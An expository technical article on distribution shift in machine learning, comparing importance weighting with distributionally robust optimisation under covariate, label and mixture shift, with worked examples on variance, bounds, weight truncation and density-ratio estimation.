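# Importance weighting and distributionally robust optimisation under covariate and mixture shift

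## What is distribution shift, and how do the two remedies respond to it?

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a statistical model and the data the model is later used on. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that record both an input X, such as an X-ray, and a label Y, such as a diagnosis, and then predicts Y for new inputs. The training examples and the future cases often come from different probability distributions, although textbook theory assumes they come from the same one. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, describes, for example, a camera company that wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other cameras, and a consultancy that supplies network-intrusion software built on four-year-old data. The distribution behind the training data is called the source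 distribution, and the one the model will be used on is called the target distribution.

Two general remedies change what training minimises. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by a weight so that the weighted source data approximate a known target distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst-case expected loss over a set of plausible distributions, so it does not need a single target.

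### What an average loss can hide

A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad a prediction is, for instance the distance between the predicted and the true value. Write θ for the adjustable parameters of a model. The expected loss of the model under a distribution P is the mean of ℓ(θ; X, Y) over all the cases P could produce. Nobody has P itself, only n examples drawn from it, so standard practice is to minimise the average over those:

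$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, justify it on the grounds that if the examples are independent draws from P, a fixed model's average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss under P. This justification covers only the mean loss under the source distribution.

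A low average loss can hide a high loss on a minority, as a small example shows. It simplifies one from *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) by leaving out the noise added to the majority. The label is the size of the input, y = |x|, so the data form a V. Eighty-five per cent of the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (the right arm of the V) and 15 per cent evenly between −1 and 0 (the left arm). The model is a straight line through the origin, with prediction θx, and the loss is the absolute error. For slopes θ between −1 and 1, the mean loss is (1 − θ)/2 on the right arm and (1 + θ)/2 on the left. ERM gives slope 1, with a loss of 0 for the majority, 1 for the minority and 0.15 on average. A flat line would have a loss of 0.5 on both arms, but ERM does not choose it because its average loss is more than three times as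 high.

Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Bird type and background together make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A standard image network trained by ERM classified 97.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but its accuracy in the group where it did worst was 60.0 per cent. This is called the worst-group accuracy, and most experiments on robust training use it as their main measure. The gap was wider on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces on which the network had to tell blond hair from dark. Its accuracy there was 94.8 per cent on average and 41.1 per cent in the worst of the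 four groups defined by hair colour and gender.

### Kinds of shift

Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to correct a model only under assumptions about what the source and target distributions have in common (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*). Each named kind of shift is such an assumption. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and the usual assumption is that one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

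Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the distribution of the label given the input, stays the same. In the opening chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives an example in which the input is a person's recent smoking habits and the label is their risk of lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk that goes with a given habit, if we ignore passive smoking and other confounding factors, as Storkey does.

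In label shift, the reverse case, the class frequencies P(Y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), does not. Lipton and colleagues imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August, on records in which 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease. In January the detector flags 5 per cent. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but it is more common, so P(Y|X) changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of pneumonia patients cough and 10 per cent of everyone else does. A coughing patient then has pneumonia with a probability of about 0.8 per cent when prevalence is 0.1 per cent, and about 30 per cent when prevalence is 5 per cent. Anyone who treated January as covariate shift would keep using the August figure. Lipton and colleagues take a rule of thumb from earlier work that covariate shift suits problems where the inputs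 cause the label, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift suits problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms.

In mixture shift, which many papers call subpopulation shift, source and target consist of the same subpopulations in different proportions:

$$P_{\text{source}} = \sum_k \pi_k P_k, \qquad P_{\text{target}} = \sum_k \pi'_k P_k$$

In mixture shift, each P_k is the distribution within one subpopulation, and only the shares π change. For example, a retailer may sell a product made by several factories, with the share from each factory varying with the supply chain. Similarly, voting intentions differ by type of work, and regions differ in their mix of jobs. Storkey thought mixture shift might be the most common form of shift, which is plausible because almost any dataset pools people or things that differ.

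Mixture shift overlaps with both label shift and covariate shift. If the subpopulations are the classes, it is label shift. If they differ only in their inputs, it is covariate shift, as in the V-shaped example, where y = |x| holds on both arms and only the share of points on each arm can change. But subpopulations often also differ in how the label depends on the input. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime, where unmeasured factors such as income and location are likely to make P(Y|X) differ between racial groups. Changing the proportions of the groups then changes P(Y|X) in the whole population.

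Reweighting inputs cannot repair a change in P(Y|X), because a weight that depends only on x multiplies every example with that x by the same number. If 30 of 100 patients with a certain finding had the disease in the source, a weight of 5 turns them into 150 of 500, and the rate is still 30 per cent, even if the target rate is different. Weights that also depend on the group or the label can change the rate, but choosing them takes some knowledge of how groups or labels behave in the target. With label noise, some training labels are wrong, so P(Y|X) changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) describes this as the opposite of covariate shift, and as more serious, because the model fits a wrong relation between input and label instead of merely concentrating on the wrong region. Inflation does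 similar damage to any model that takes sums of money as inputs, because the same figure on a loan application is worth less than it was ten years ago.

### The two objectives

When the target is known, importance weighting replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}$$

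The importance weight w is the ratio of an input's probability in the target to its probability in the source. Under covariate shift, weighting the source losses by w makes their average an unbiased estimate of the target loss. Under label shift, the weight is the ratio of class frequencies instead. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) presents importance weighting as a standard correction for the bias of ERM under covariate shift.

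When the target is unknown, DRO puts a maximum inside the minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; X, Y)\big]$$

The uncertainty set 𝒬 contains every distribution that the modeller wants to guard against. It might contain all distributions within some distance of the source, as measured by an f-divergence for example, all mixtures of a few labelled groups, or all subpopulations above a certain size. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad set can produce overly pessimistic models, because they are fitted to worst cases that would never occur.

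In the V-shaped example, the two remedies choose different lines. Suppose the modeller knows that 70 per cent of the target lies on the left arm. Importance weighting then gives points on the left a weight of 0.70/0.15, about 4.7, and points on the right a weight of 0.30/0.85, about 0.35. The best line under these weights has slope −1 and a target loss of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the ERM line. If the modeller knows only that the target is some mixture of the two arms, distributionally robust optimisation minimises the largest expected loss over those mixtures, which is the loss on the worse arm. The flat line achieves the minimum, 0.5.

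The flat line has a loss of 0.5 under every mixture, including the original one, where ERM had 0.15. The weighted line has a lower loss than the flat line if the modeller was right about the target, but its loss is 0.85 if the target turns out to be the source. Weighting is therefore very useful when the modeller has good information about the target, but relying on bad information can be worse than having none. In many applications, little is known about the target. Duchi and colleagues note that lenders in the United States are not allowed to ask loan applicants about race, except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules, so a lender may not know which applicants belong to a minority or how large that minority is.

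### Neither remedy supplies missing data

Both objectives reweight examples that have already been collected. Importance weighting therefore requires the source to cover the target, meaning that p_source(x) > 0 wherever p_target(x) > 0. Where this fails, the weight is undefined and there is no example to apply it to. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) describes weighting as a tool for cases where source and target share support, the region where a distribution has nonzero probability. For label shift with a finite number of classes, Lipton and colleagues say the training data should contain examples from every class that can occur in the target.

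DRO has the same limit, which is easier to overlook because "worst case" suggests protection against anything. If 𝒬 consists of reweighted versions of the source, the maximum runs only over what the source contains. If the left arm of the V is removed from the source, ERM and DRO both give slope 1 with zero training loss, and in a target that includes the left arm, the loss there is 1, as before. Some versions of DRO measure distance by how far the data would have to move (the Wasserstein distance), and their sets do include inputs slightly displaced from those observed. This gives some protection close to the data. However, a displaced input typically keeps its old label, so the method has no information about regions where the labels behave differently. Only new examples or outside knowledge of the relation between X and Y can help there.

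The coverage condition can also hold when a group has few examples. The 56 waterbirds on land satisfy it, but a large weight increases the influence of each example without adding new ones.

### Misspecified and interpolating models

The weights changed the answer in the V-shaped example because a straight line through the origin cannot follow both arms. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relation everywhere, and the weights determine where it is wrong. Byrd and Lipton illustrate this with a straight line fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial, where changing the weights typically changes the line.

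If the model is instead allowed a separate slope on each side of zero, it can fit both arms exactly, with slopes 1 and −1, and the loss is zero everywhere. ERM, DRO and any positive weighting of the two arms then give the same solution. In his chapter for Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Storkey argued from cases of this sort that if the model of P(Y|X) is right, a change in P(X) calls for no change in the model. He held that the gains others had reported from weighting were computational, because weighting lets one use a simple model that is good enough in the region the target occupies and saves the effort of modelling the rest. The argument is hard to dispute for correct models. With few or noisy data the weights can still change the estimate, but a correct model can converge to the truth without them. How far the argument applies in practice depends on how often models are correct.

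Deep neural networks are usually flexible enough to fit every training example, whether or not they have captured the true relation. A model that does this is called an interpolating model. If the labels are noisy, it fits the noise too, which a correct model would not. Interpolation constrains a model only at the training points, so its predictions between them may be almost anything.

Sagawa and colleagues point out that a model with zero training loss is already optimal for both the average and worst-case objectives. Their Waterbirds network, trained by ERM, classified every training image correctly in every group, so reweighting those images could not have revealed any errors to correct. On images it had not seen, its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent.

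## What does importance weighting guarantee when the target distribution is known?

Weighting each source loss by w(x) gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss because the source density cancels. Write p_s and p_t for the densities of the inputs in the source and the target. Under covariate shift, for any fixed θ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)\,\ell(\theta;X,Y)\big]=\int p_s(x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,Y)\mid X=x\big]\,dx=\int p_t(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,Y)\mid X=x\big]\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\big]$$

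The average loss at a given x depends on P(Y|X), which is the same in the source and the target under covariate shift. The cancellation also requires the source to have positive probability wherever the target does. Setting the loss to 1 shows that the weights average 1 over the source. For other kinds of shift, the same cancellation works if the weights are the ratio of the target to the source joint probability of x and y.

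The identity concerns the average over all possible source samples for a θ fixed in advance, but training chooses θ using a single sample. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover which θ weighted training approaches as the sample grows, and how far from it the trained θ is likely to be at a given sample size.

### Which model each method converges to

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows which weights are asymptotically best for parametric models (those with a fixed number of parameters). It studies maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable and is ERM with the loss −log p_θ(y|x). If the model is misspecified, the best weight is the ratio p_t/p_s. The weighted estimate then converges to the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the target, whereas the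 unweighted estimate converges to those with the lowest expected loss on the source. If the model is correct, both estimates converge to the true parameters, and uniform weights are best because they give a smaller variance.

Two points are enough to see the difference. Suppose the only possible examples are (1, 1) and (2, 4), with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in the source and 0.2 and 0.8 in the target. The model is y = θx, with squared loss. With unlimited source data, ERM minimises

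$$0.8\,(\theta-1)^2+0.2\,(2\theta-4)^2$$

and the minimum is at θ = 2.4/1.6 = 1.5. This line predicts 3 at x = 2, where the answer is 4, and the target puts most of its probability there. Its target loss is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.85. The importance weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the first point and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the second. They turn the coefficients 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.2 and 0.8, and the minimum moves to θ = 6.6/3.4 ≈ 1.94, with a target loss of 0.19. The improvement has a price on the source, where the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.71.

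If the model has an intercept, the line y = 3x − 2 passes through both points. Its loss is zero on each, so it minimises the weighted loss for any positive weights.

Real labels are noisy, so even a correct model has a positive loss, but the true parameter still minimises the expected log loss under any distribution of inputs. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that, at any single input x, the expected log loss of a parameter θ exceeds that of the true parameter by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predicted label distributions, which is never negative. The true parameter is therefore best at every x, and averaging over inputs preserves this.

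### The cost in variance

When both methods approach the same θ, the choice between them comes down to precision. The variance of a weighted average of n losses is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w^2\ell^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell]^2\Big)$$

The weight enters squared, so a few large weights can dominate. Survey statisticians summarise the damage with the effective sample size, which for weights w₁, …, w_n is

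$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\;\approx\;\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w^2]}$$

Kish's design effect, n/n_eff, depends only on how much the weights vary relative to their mean, which is 1 for importance weights. *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) uses it to approximate how much precision is lost when researchers carry results from one population to another. The approximation is rough because the exact variance also depends on whether the large weights fall on examples with large losses.

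A shift between two normal distributions shows how quickly the effective sample size can shrink. Let the source inputs follow N(0, 1) and the target inputs N(μ, 1). The weight is w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2), and its mean square under the source is exp(μ²). A sample of 10,000 therefore has an effective size of about 3,700 when the target mean is one standard deviation from the source mean, 180 at two standard deviations, and 1 at three.

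The same shift harms a correct model far less if it is trained without weights. Suppose the correct model is a line through the origin, y = θx plus noise of variance 1. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) restates Shimodaira's formula for the large-sample variance of the weighted estimate. For this line, the formula gives an excess target loss (the loss beyond that of the best θ) proportional to exp(μ²)(4μ² + 1)/(μ² + 1). Without weights, the excess is proportional to μ² + 1. The last two columns of the table show each as a multiple of the excess when source and target coincide.

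| Target mean μ | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 examples are worth | Excess loss, unweighted | Excess loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 55 | 180 | 5 | 190 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 1 | 10 | 30,000 |

The last row needs care because large-sample formulas are unreliable when the effective sample size is one. The largest of 10,000 draws from N(0, 1) is typically about 3.85, and a fifth of the target N(3, 1) lies above that. The source formally covers the target, since a normal density is positive everywhere, but a realistic sample does not. The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size computed from the observed weights, can also miss the problem. It typically comes out at a few dozen instead of one, because the mean squared weight comes mostly from inputs near x = 6, which a sample of 10,000 almost never contains.

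Shifts in inputs unrelated to the label also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose four independent inputs each shift by one standard deviation, and only the first affects Y. The mean squared weight for all four together is exp(4), so 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 180. If the model uses only the first input, weights based on that input alone are still valid, and the effective sample size is about 3,700. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) develops this idea for representations that keep everything relevant to the label. If the representation is fixed, the model class has fixed finite dimension, and a nondegeneracy condition holds, weighting on the representation still gives an excess loss of order 1/n, but with a strictly smaller constant than weighting on the raw inputs. In practice, it is difficult to learn a representation that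 discards only the irrelevant part of the shift.

### Bounds for finite samples

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, asked what one can promise at a given sample size. They assumed known weights and a loss between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ a model fixed in advance satisfies

$$\text{target loss}\;\le\;\text{weighted source loss}+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

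The largest weight, M, appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n. When n is large, the bound depends mainly on the mean squared weight, so a large weight does little harm if it is rare enough. In the two-point example, M is 4 and the mean squared weight is 3.25. With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.15, compared with 0.08 for 1,000 unweighted examples drawn from the target. Choosing among a finite number of models adds the logarithm of that number to log(1/δ).

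Cortes and colleagues also proved that the error can actually depend on the mean squared weight, E[w²]. A model that is wrong on every example, with loss 1 each time, has a target loss of 1, but its weighted source loss is the average of the weights, which fluctuates around 1. If the model class contains such a model, and the weights vary enough relative to their maximum, then with at least a small fixed probability, the weighted loss of some model in the class differs from its target loss by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/4n).

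Importance weights often have no maximum. For example, the ratio of two normal densities with the same variance and different means grows without limit in one direction. For unbounded weights, Cortes and colleagues proved a bound that holds for all models in a class at once and requires only that the mean squared weight be finite. Its margin shrinks like n^(−3/8), up to logarithmic factors, instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes over six times as much data instead of four times. The constants are also large. For the normal example at μ = 2 and a model class of the lowest complexity, the margin at 95 per cent confidence drops below 1, the largest possible loss, only after about 35,000 examples. Bounds of this kind are usually loose, and this one is best read as a proof that weighting works given enough data.

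If the mean squared weight is infinite, even that assurance no longer holds. For normal distributions, this happens when the source's standard deviation is no more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios on both sides of this threshold on a classification task in the plane, with source and target each a mixture of two normal distributions. At a ratio of 0.75, the weighted classifier learned the task fairly quickly. At 0.3, its error was still close to 50 per cent after 5,000 training points, and the error varied widely from run to run. They explain the failure using a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10. The most extreme of n source points then gets a weight of order n^0.99, almost as large as the sample size, so the choice of model depends on a handful of points.

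Many practitioners divide the weights by their sum. This caps each weight at 1 but introduces a bias, and one example can still have most of the total weight.

### Whether flexible models need the weights

For small parametric models, the results so far support weighting if the model is wrong and the effective sample size is large enough. For flexible models, the theory has moved mostly towards leaving the weights out, though there is one important objection.

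Ge and colleagues strengthened Shimodaira's result for correct models. Shimodaira had compared unweighted maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of it, in the limit of infinite data. Ge and colleagues proved that, above a certain sample size, no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case over nearby true parameters. Its excess target loss is of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithm, where I_S and I_T are the *Fisher information* matrices of the source and the target, which measure how precisely the data determine each parameter. The excess is large when the target depends on parameters about which the source has little information. Unlike their result for weighted likelihood, this one does not require the density ratio to be bounded.

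They argue that it increasingly matters in practice because today's models have enough parameters to be approximately correct. This argument has weaker support than the theorem, whose proof assumes an exactly correct model and, in its general form, a loss with a single minimum. The proof also needs a sample larger than some polynomial in the number of parameters d. The required sample size is of order d³ for linear regression under a large shift and at least d⁴ for their logistic regression example, though they concede that the latter may not be tight. Models with more parameters than training examples fall far short of this requirement.

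Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) reached a similar conclusion for kernel ridge regression in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*. This method minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ‖f‖² over a large, often infinite-dimensional, class of functions, where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions. If the true function belongs to the class and no weight exceeds B, the unweighted method achieves the best possible worst-case rate up to a logarithmic factor, and in a class of dimension D its target error is of order BD/n. The factor of B comes from the shift, and no method can avoid it for every source and target whose weights are bounded by B.

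The guarantee depends on choosing the right penalty, which gets smaller as B grows, so a modeller who drops the weights still has to know roughly how large the shift is. A penalty tuned for the source smooths too much in regions that are common in the target but rare in the source, because there are few data there to offset it. Without a shift, minimising the training error over all functions no rougher than the true one works equally well. But Ma and colleagues constructed problems with a shift in which B grows like n^(2/3) and the target error of this procedure never falls below a constant, while penalised regression converges at the rate n^(−2/9).

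Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, object that most work on flexible models assumes the true function lies in the model class. This assumption fails, for example, when the true function has a jump and the class contains only smooth functions, however many. They analysed kernel ridge regression without the assumption and found the same division as Shimodaira. If the class contains the true function, every weighting gives the same limit. Otherwise, with uniform weights the estimate converges to the function in the class that is closest to the truth on the source distribution, and with importance weights to the one closest on the target.

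The two positions are compatible because they differ mainly on how wrong flexible models are. Gogolashvili and colleagues accept that adding capacity brings a model closer to being correctly specified and so makes it more robust to covariate shift. The benefit of weighting is the gap between the best fit for the source and the best fit for the target. This gap shrinks as the model grows, but the effective sample size does not improve. All of these results concern estimators that converge to one well-defined solution as the data grow, and networks that fit every training example raise a separate difficulty.

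### Truncating and flattening the weights

Even a modeller who knows the exact ratio may do better with a compromise between full weighting and no weighting. The simplest compromise is truncation, which replaces every weight above a threshold τ with τ.

Ma and colleagues studied weights that have no maximum but a finite mean square V². Their proof for unweighted regression does not appear to carry over to this case, so they returned to weighting and truncated the weights at √(nV²), where n is the sample size. This threshold is plausible because the weights exceed τ on at most V²/τ of the target's probability, so truncation at τ removes no more than that. At their threshold this bound is V/√n, which vanishes as the sample grows. With this rule, weighted kernel regression again achieves the best possible worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under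 Covariate Shift* (2026) uses truncated weights of this kind to put a confidence region around the whole estimated function, with the region's size measured on the target.

This truncation is mild. In the normal example with μ = 2 and 10,000 examples, the threshold is about 740, while the largest weight is typically about 300, so most samples would be left unchanged. Capping a fixed share of the weights can have a much larger effect. The top 1 per cent of source points in that example represent 37 per cent of the target, so levelling their weights gives up much of the correction. Cortes and colleagues saw this effect in their experiment, where capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1 per cent of weights and then made the classifier worse. They expected caps to help more when large weights result from estimation error. In the same experiment, sorting the weights into quantiles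 and replacing each weight with its quantile's average sped up learning compared with the raw weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues also find that truncation can improve the rate of convergence, again only if the threshold is well chosen.

Shimodaira's own compromise acts on all the weights. At moderate sample sizes, he found, the best weights lie between the ratio and uniform weights. The version that Kimura and Hino attribute to him raises the ratio to a power:

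$$w_\lambda(x)=\left(\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}\right)^{\lambda},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

Raising the importance weights to the power λ gives ERM at λ = 0 and full importance weighting at λ = 1. ERM is stable but usually converges to the wrong answer if the model is misspecified. For normal distributions with equal variance, w_λ is proportional to the importance weight for a target with mean λμ, so λ = ½ corresponds to a target half as far from the source. At μ = 2, using λ = ½ instead of λ = 1 raises the effective sample size of 10,000 examples from 180 to 3,700.

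In the two-point example, λ = ½ turns the weights 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2. The fitted slope is 1.8 and the target loss is 0.26, compared with 0.85 for ERM and 0.19 for full weighting. The effective sample size is 64 per cent of n, compared with 31 per cent under full weighting. Setting λ = ½ therefore achieves most of the reduction in target loss while losing about half as much effective sample size as full weighting does. This trade-off could be less favourable if the model were more badly wrong or the shift were larger.

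The right power is hard to know in advance. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), it depends on the severity of the shift, the tail of the density ratio, the accuracy of the estimated ratio, the noise, and the degree of misspecification. Shimodaira chose the weights with an information criterion, which estimates the expected target loss and corrects for having fitted the model to the same data. Another option is to train with several powers and compare the results by cross-validation on source data. Ordinary cross-validation is biased here because it measures source loss, so the held-out losses need the full weights (λ = 1), which make the comparison high-variance again. With an effective sample size of 180, the difference between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 may be mostly noise. This is the main reason to average models fitted with different powers instead of choosing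 one.

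## Where do the weights come from, and what do errors in them cost?

Most guarantees for importance weighting assume the ratio p_t/p_s is known. In practice, a modeller must usually estimate it from labelled source data and some unlabelled target inputs. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls it naive to estimate each density and divide, because density estimates deteriorate in high dimensions and the division amplifies their errors where the source density is near zero. For example, estimating a source density of 0.02 as 0.01 is a small error for a density estimate, but it doubles the weight.

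The ratio can also be much simpler than either density. Suppose two hospitals photograph the same kinds of skin lesion, and the only difference is that one hospital's photographs tend to be brighter. The distribution of the photographs is complicated, but the ratio depends only on brightness. So it makes sense to estimate the ratio directly, and there are three common ways to do this.

### Matching, fitting and classifying

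Kernel mean matching weights the source points so that their average features equal the target's. If the features are x and x², for example, the weighted source has the target's mean and variance, though it may still differ in other ways. Huang, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, used a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are and implicitly defines a set of features, possibly an infinite one. With a rich enough kernel, two distributions with the same average features are identical, so with unlimited data the only solution is the true density ratio.

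With m source inputs xᵢ and m′ target inputs x′ⱼ, the weights β solve a quadratic program:

$$\min_\beta\;\tfrac12\beta^\top K\beta-\kappa^\top\beta\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\beta_i\le B,\;\;\Big|\sum_i\beta_i-m\Big|\le m\epsilon$$

Here K_ij = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) and κᵢ = (m/m′)Σⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ). The κ term increases the weight on source points with many target points nearby. The K term penalises weight on source points that are close together, so the weight in a crowded region is spread across its points.

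Huang and colleagues proved that if the true weights are at most B, weighting m source points by them matches the average features of m′ target points up to an error of order √(B²/m + 1/m′). The bound does not depend on the input dimension, but when B = 100, the source term B²/m is as large for 10,000 weighted points as for one unweighted point. The result applies to the true weights and does not guarantee that the program finds them.

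In their experiments, a straight line fitted to noisy data from a cubic curve had a lower target error over 100 trials with the estimated weights than with the true ratio. This is plausibly because estimated weights also correct chance imbalances in the sample, which the true ratio does not. On benchmark data with deliberately biased training samples, kernel mean matching beat unweighted training in all 23 experiments and was the most accurate method in 13. However, the method scales poorly because K has an entry for every pair of source points. Lipton and colleagues could run a version of it on only about 8,000 examples.

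The second approach treats the ratio as an unknown function and fits a model g(x) to it. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, minimised the squared error of g. This looks impossible without knowing w, but expanding the square removes the difficulty:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(g-w)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[g^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[g]+\text{constant}$$

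The cross term E_source[wg] equals E_target[g] because the source density cancels, and both remaining averages can be estimated from samples. In the two-point example, let g(1) = a and g(2) = b. The objective is ½(0.8a² + 0.2b²) − (0.2a + 0.8b), and its minimum is at the correct weights, a = 0.25 and b = 4. For continuous inputs, g is usually a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target points. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) uses the same kind of model, but maximises the average of log g over the target while requiring g to average 1 over the source.

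The third approach trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Let η(x) be the probability it gives that x came from the target, and let π_s and π_t be the shares of source and target inputs in its training data. By Bayes' rule, η/(1 − η) equals π_t p_t/(π_s p_s), so

$$w(x)=\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_t}\,\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$$

With 9,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, a classifier output of 0.1 gives a weight of 1, and an output of 0.5 gives a weight of 9. Any probabilistic classifier works, so this is the easiest method to apply to images or text. But the formula needs accurate probabilities, especially near 1. With equal sample sizes, outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 give weights of 99 and 999, although the difference barely affects the classifier's accuracy. *KMM-CP* (2026) prefers kernel mean matching for this reason, and because a classifier's weights can have high variance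 where source and target overlap little.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori placed logistic regression, kernel mean matching, KLIEP and least-squares fitting in one framework, where each method minimises a Bregman divergence. Bregman divergences are a family of error measures that includes the squared distance.

### Why high dimensions defeat ratio estimation

Small differences add up across inputs. Suppose 160 independent inputs each shift by half a standard deviation. The best possible classifier tells source from target correctly about 60 per cent of the time using one input, and 99.9 per cent of the time using all 160. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two full distributions is 20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), and a typical source example has a true weight of about two billionths.

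Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifier-based estimates typically become unreliable at about this point, a problem they called the density chasm. When two distributions are this far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly even with a poor estimate of the ratio, so its loss does little to distinguish good estimates from bad ones. To rule out other causes, they tried a one-dimensional problem with a correct one-parameter model and searched exhaustively for the best parameter value. The estimate from 10,000 samples was still far off, and over the range they tested, reducing the error linearly took exponentially more data.

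Their remedy is to create intermediate datasets that gradually change one distribution into the other, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. On the one-dimensional problem, this did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. They tested it on measuring statistical dependence and modelling images, and it is doubtful that it would help importance weighting much. In the earlier normal example, a shift of three standard deviations is only 4.5 nats, yet 10,000 examples had an effective sample size of about one even with exact weights, so a better estimate of an extreme ratio would not raise it.

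Theoretical work also tends to leave out the hard case, in which the density ratio is unbounded and must be estimated. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes that the ratio is bounded, or that it is unbounded but known exactly.

### Label shift needs one weight per class

Under label shift the weight depends only on the class, so k classes need just k weights, however complicated the inputs are. But the target data have no labels to count. Lipton and colleagues solved this by training a classifier f on the source data and treating it as a black box.

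Let ŷ = f(x) be the predicted class. The prediction depends on the true class only through x, and label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, so the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in source and target. Therefore

$$p_t(\hat y)=\sum_y p_s(\hat y\mid y)\,p_t(y)=\sum_y p_s(\hat y,y)\,\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}$$

or μ = Cw in matrix form. The confusion matrix C holds the share of source examples with each combination of predicted and true class, measured on held-out data. The vector μ holds the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to each class. Solving the system gives the weights.

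Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of source patients have pneumonia, and that the classifier flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. In the target it flags 27.5 per cent. With flagged patients in the first row and pneumonia in the first column, the system is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.08&0.045\\0.02&0.855\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.275\\0.725\end{pmatrix}$$

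The solution is w₁ = 3 and w₀ ≈ 0.78, so the true prevalence in the target is 30 per cent.

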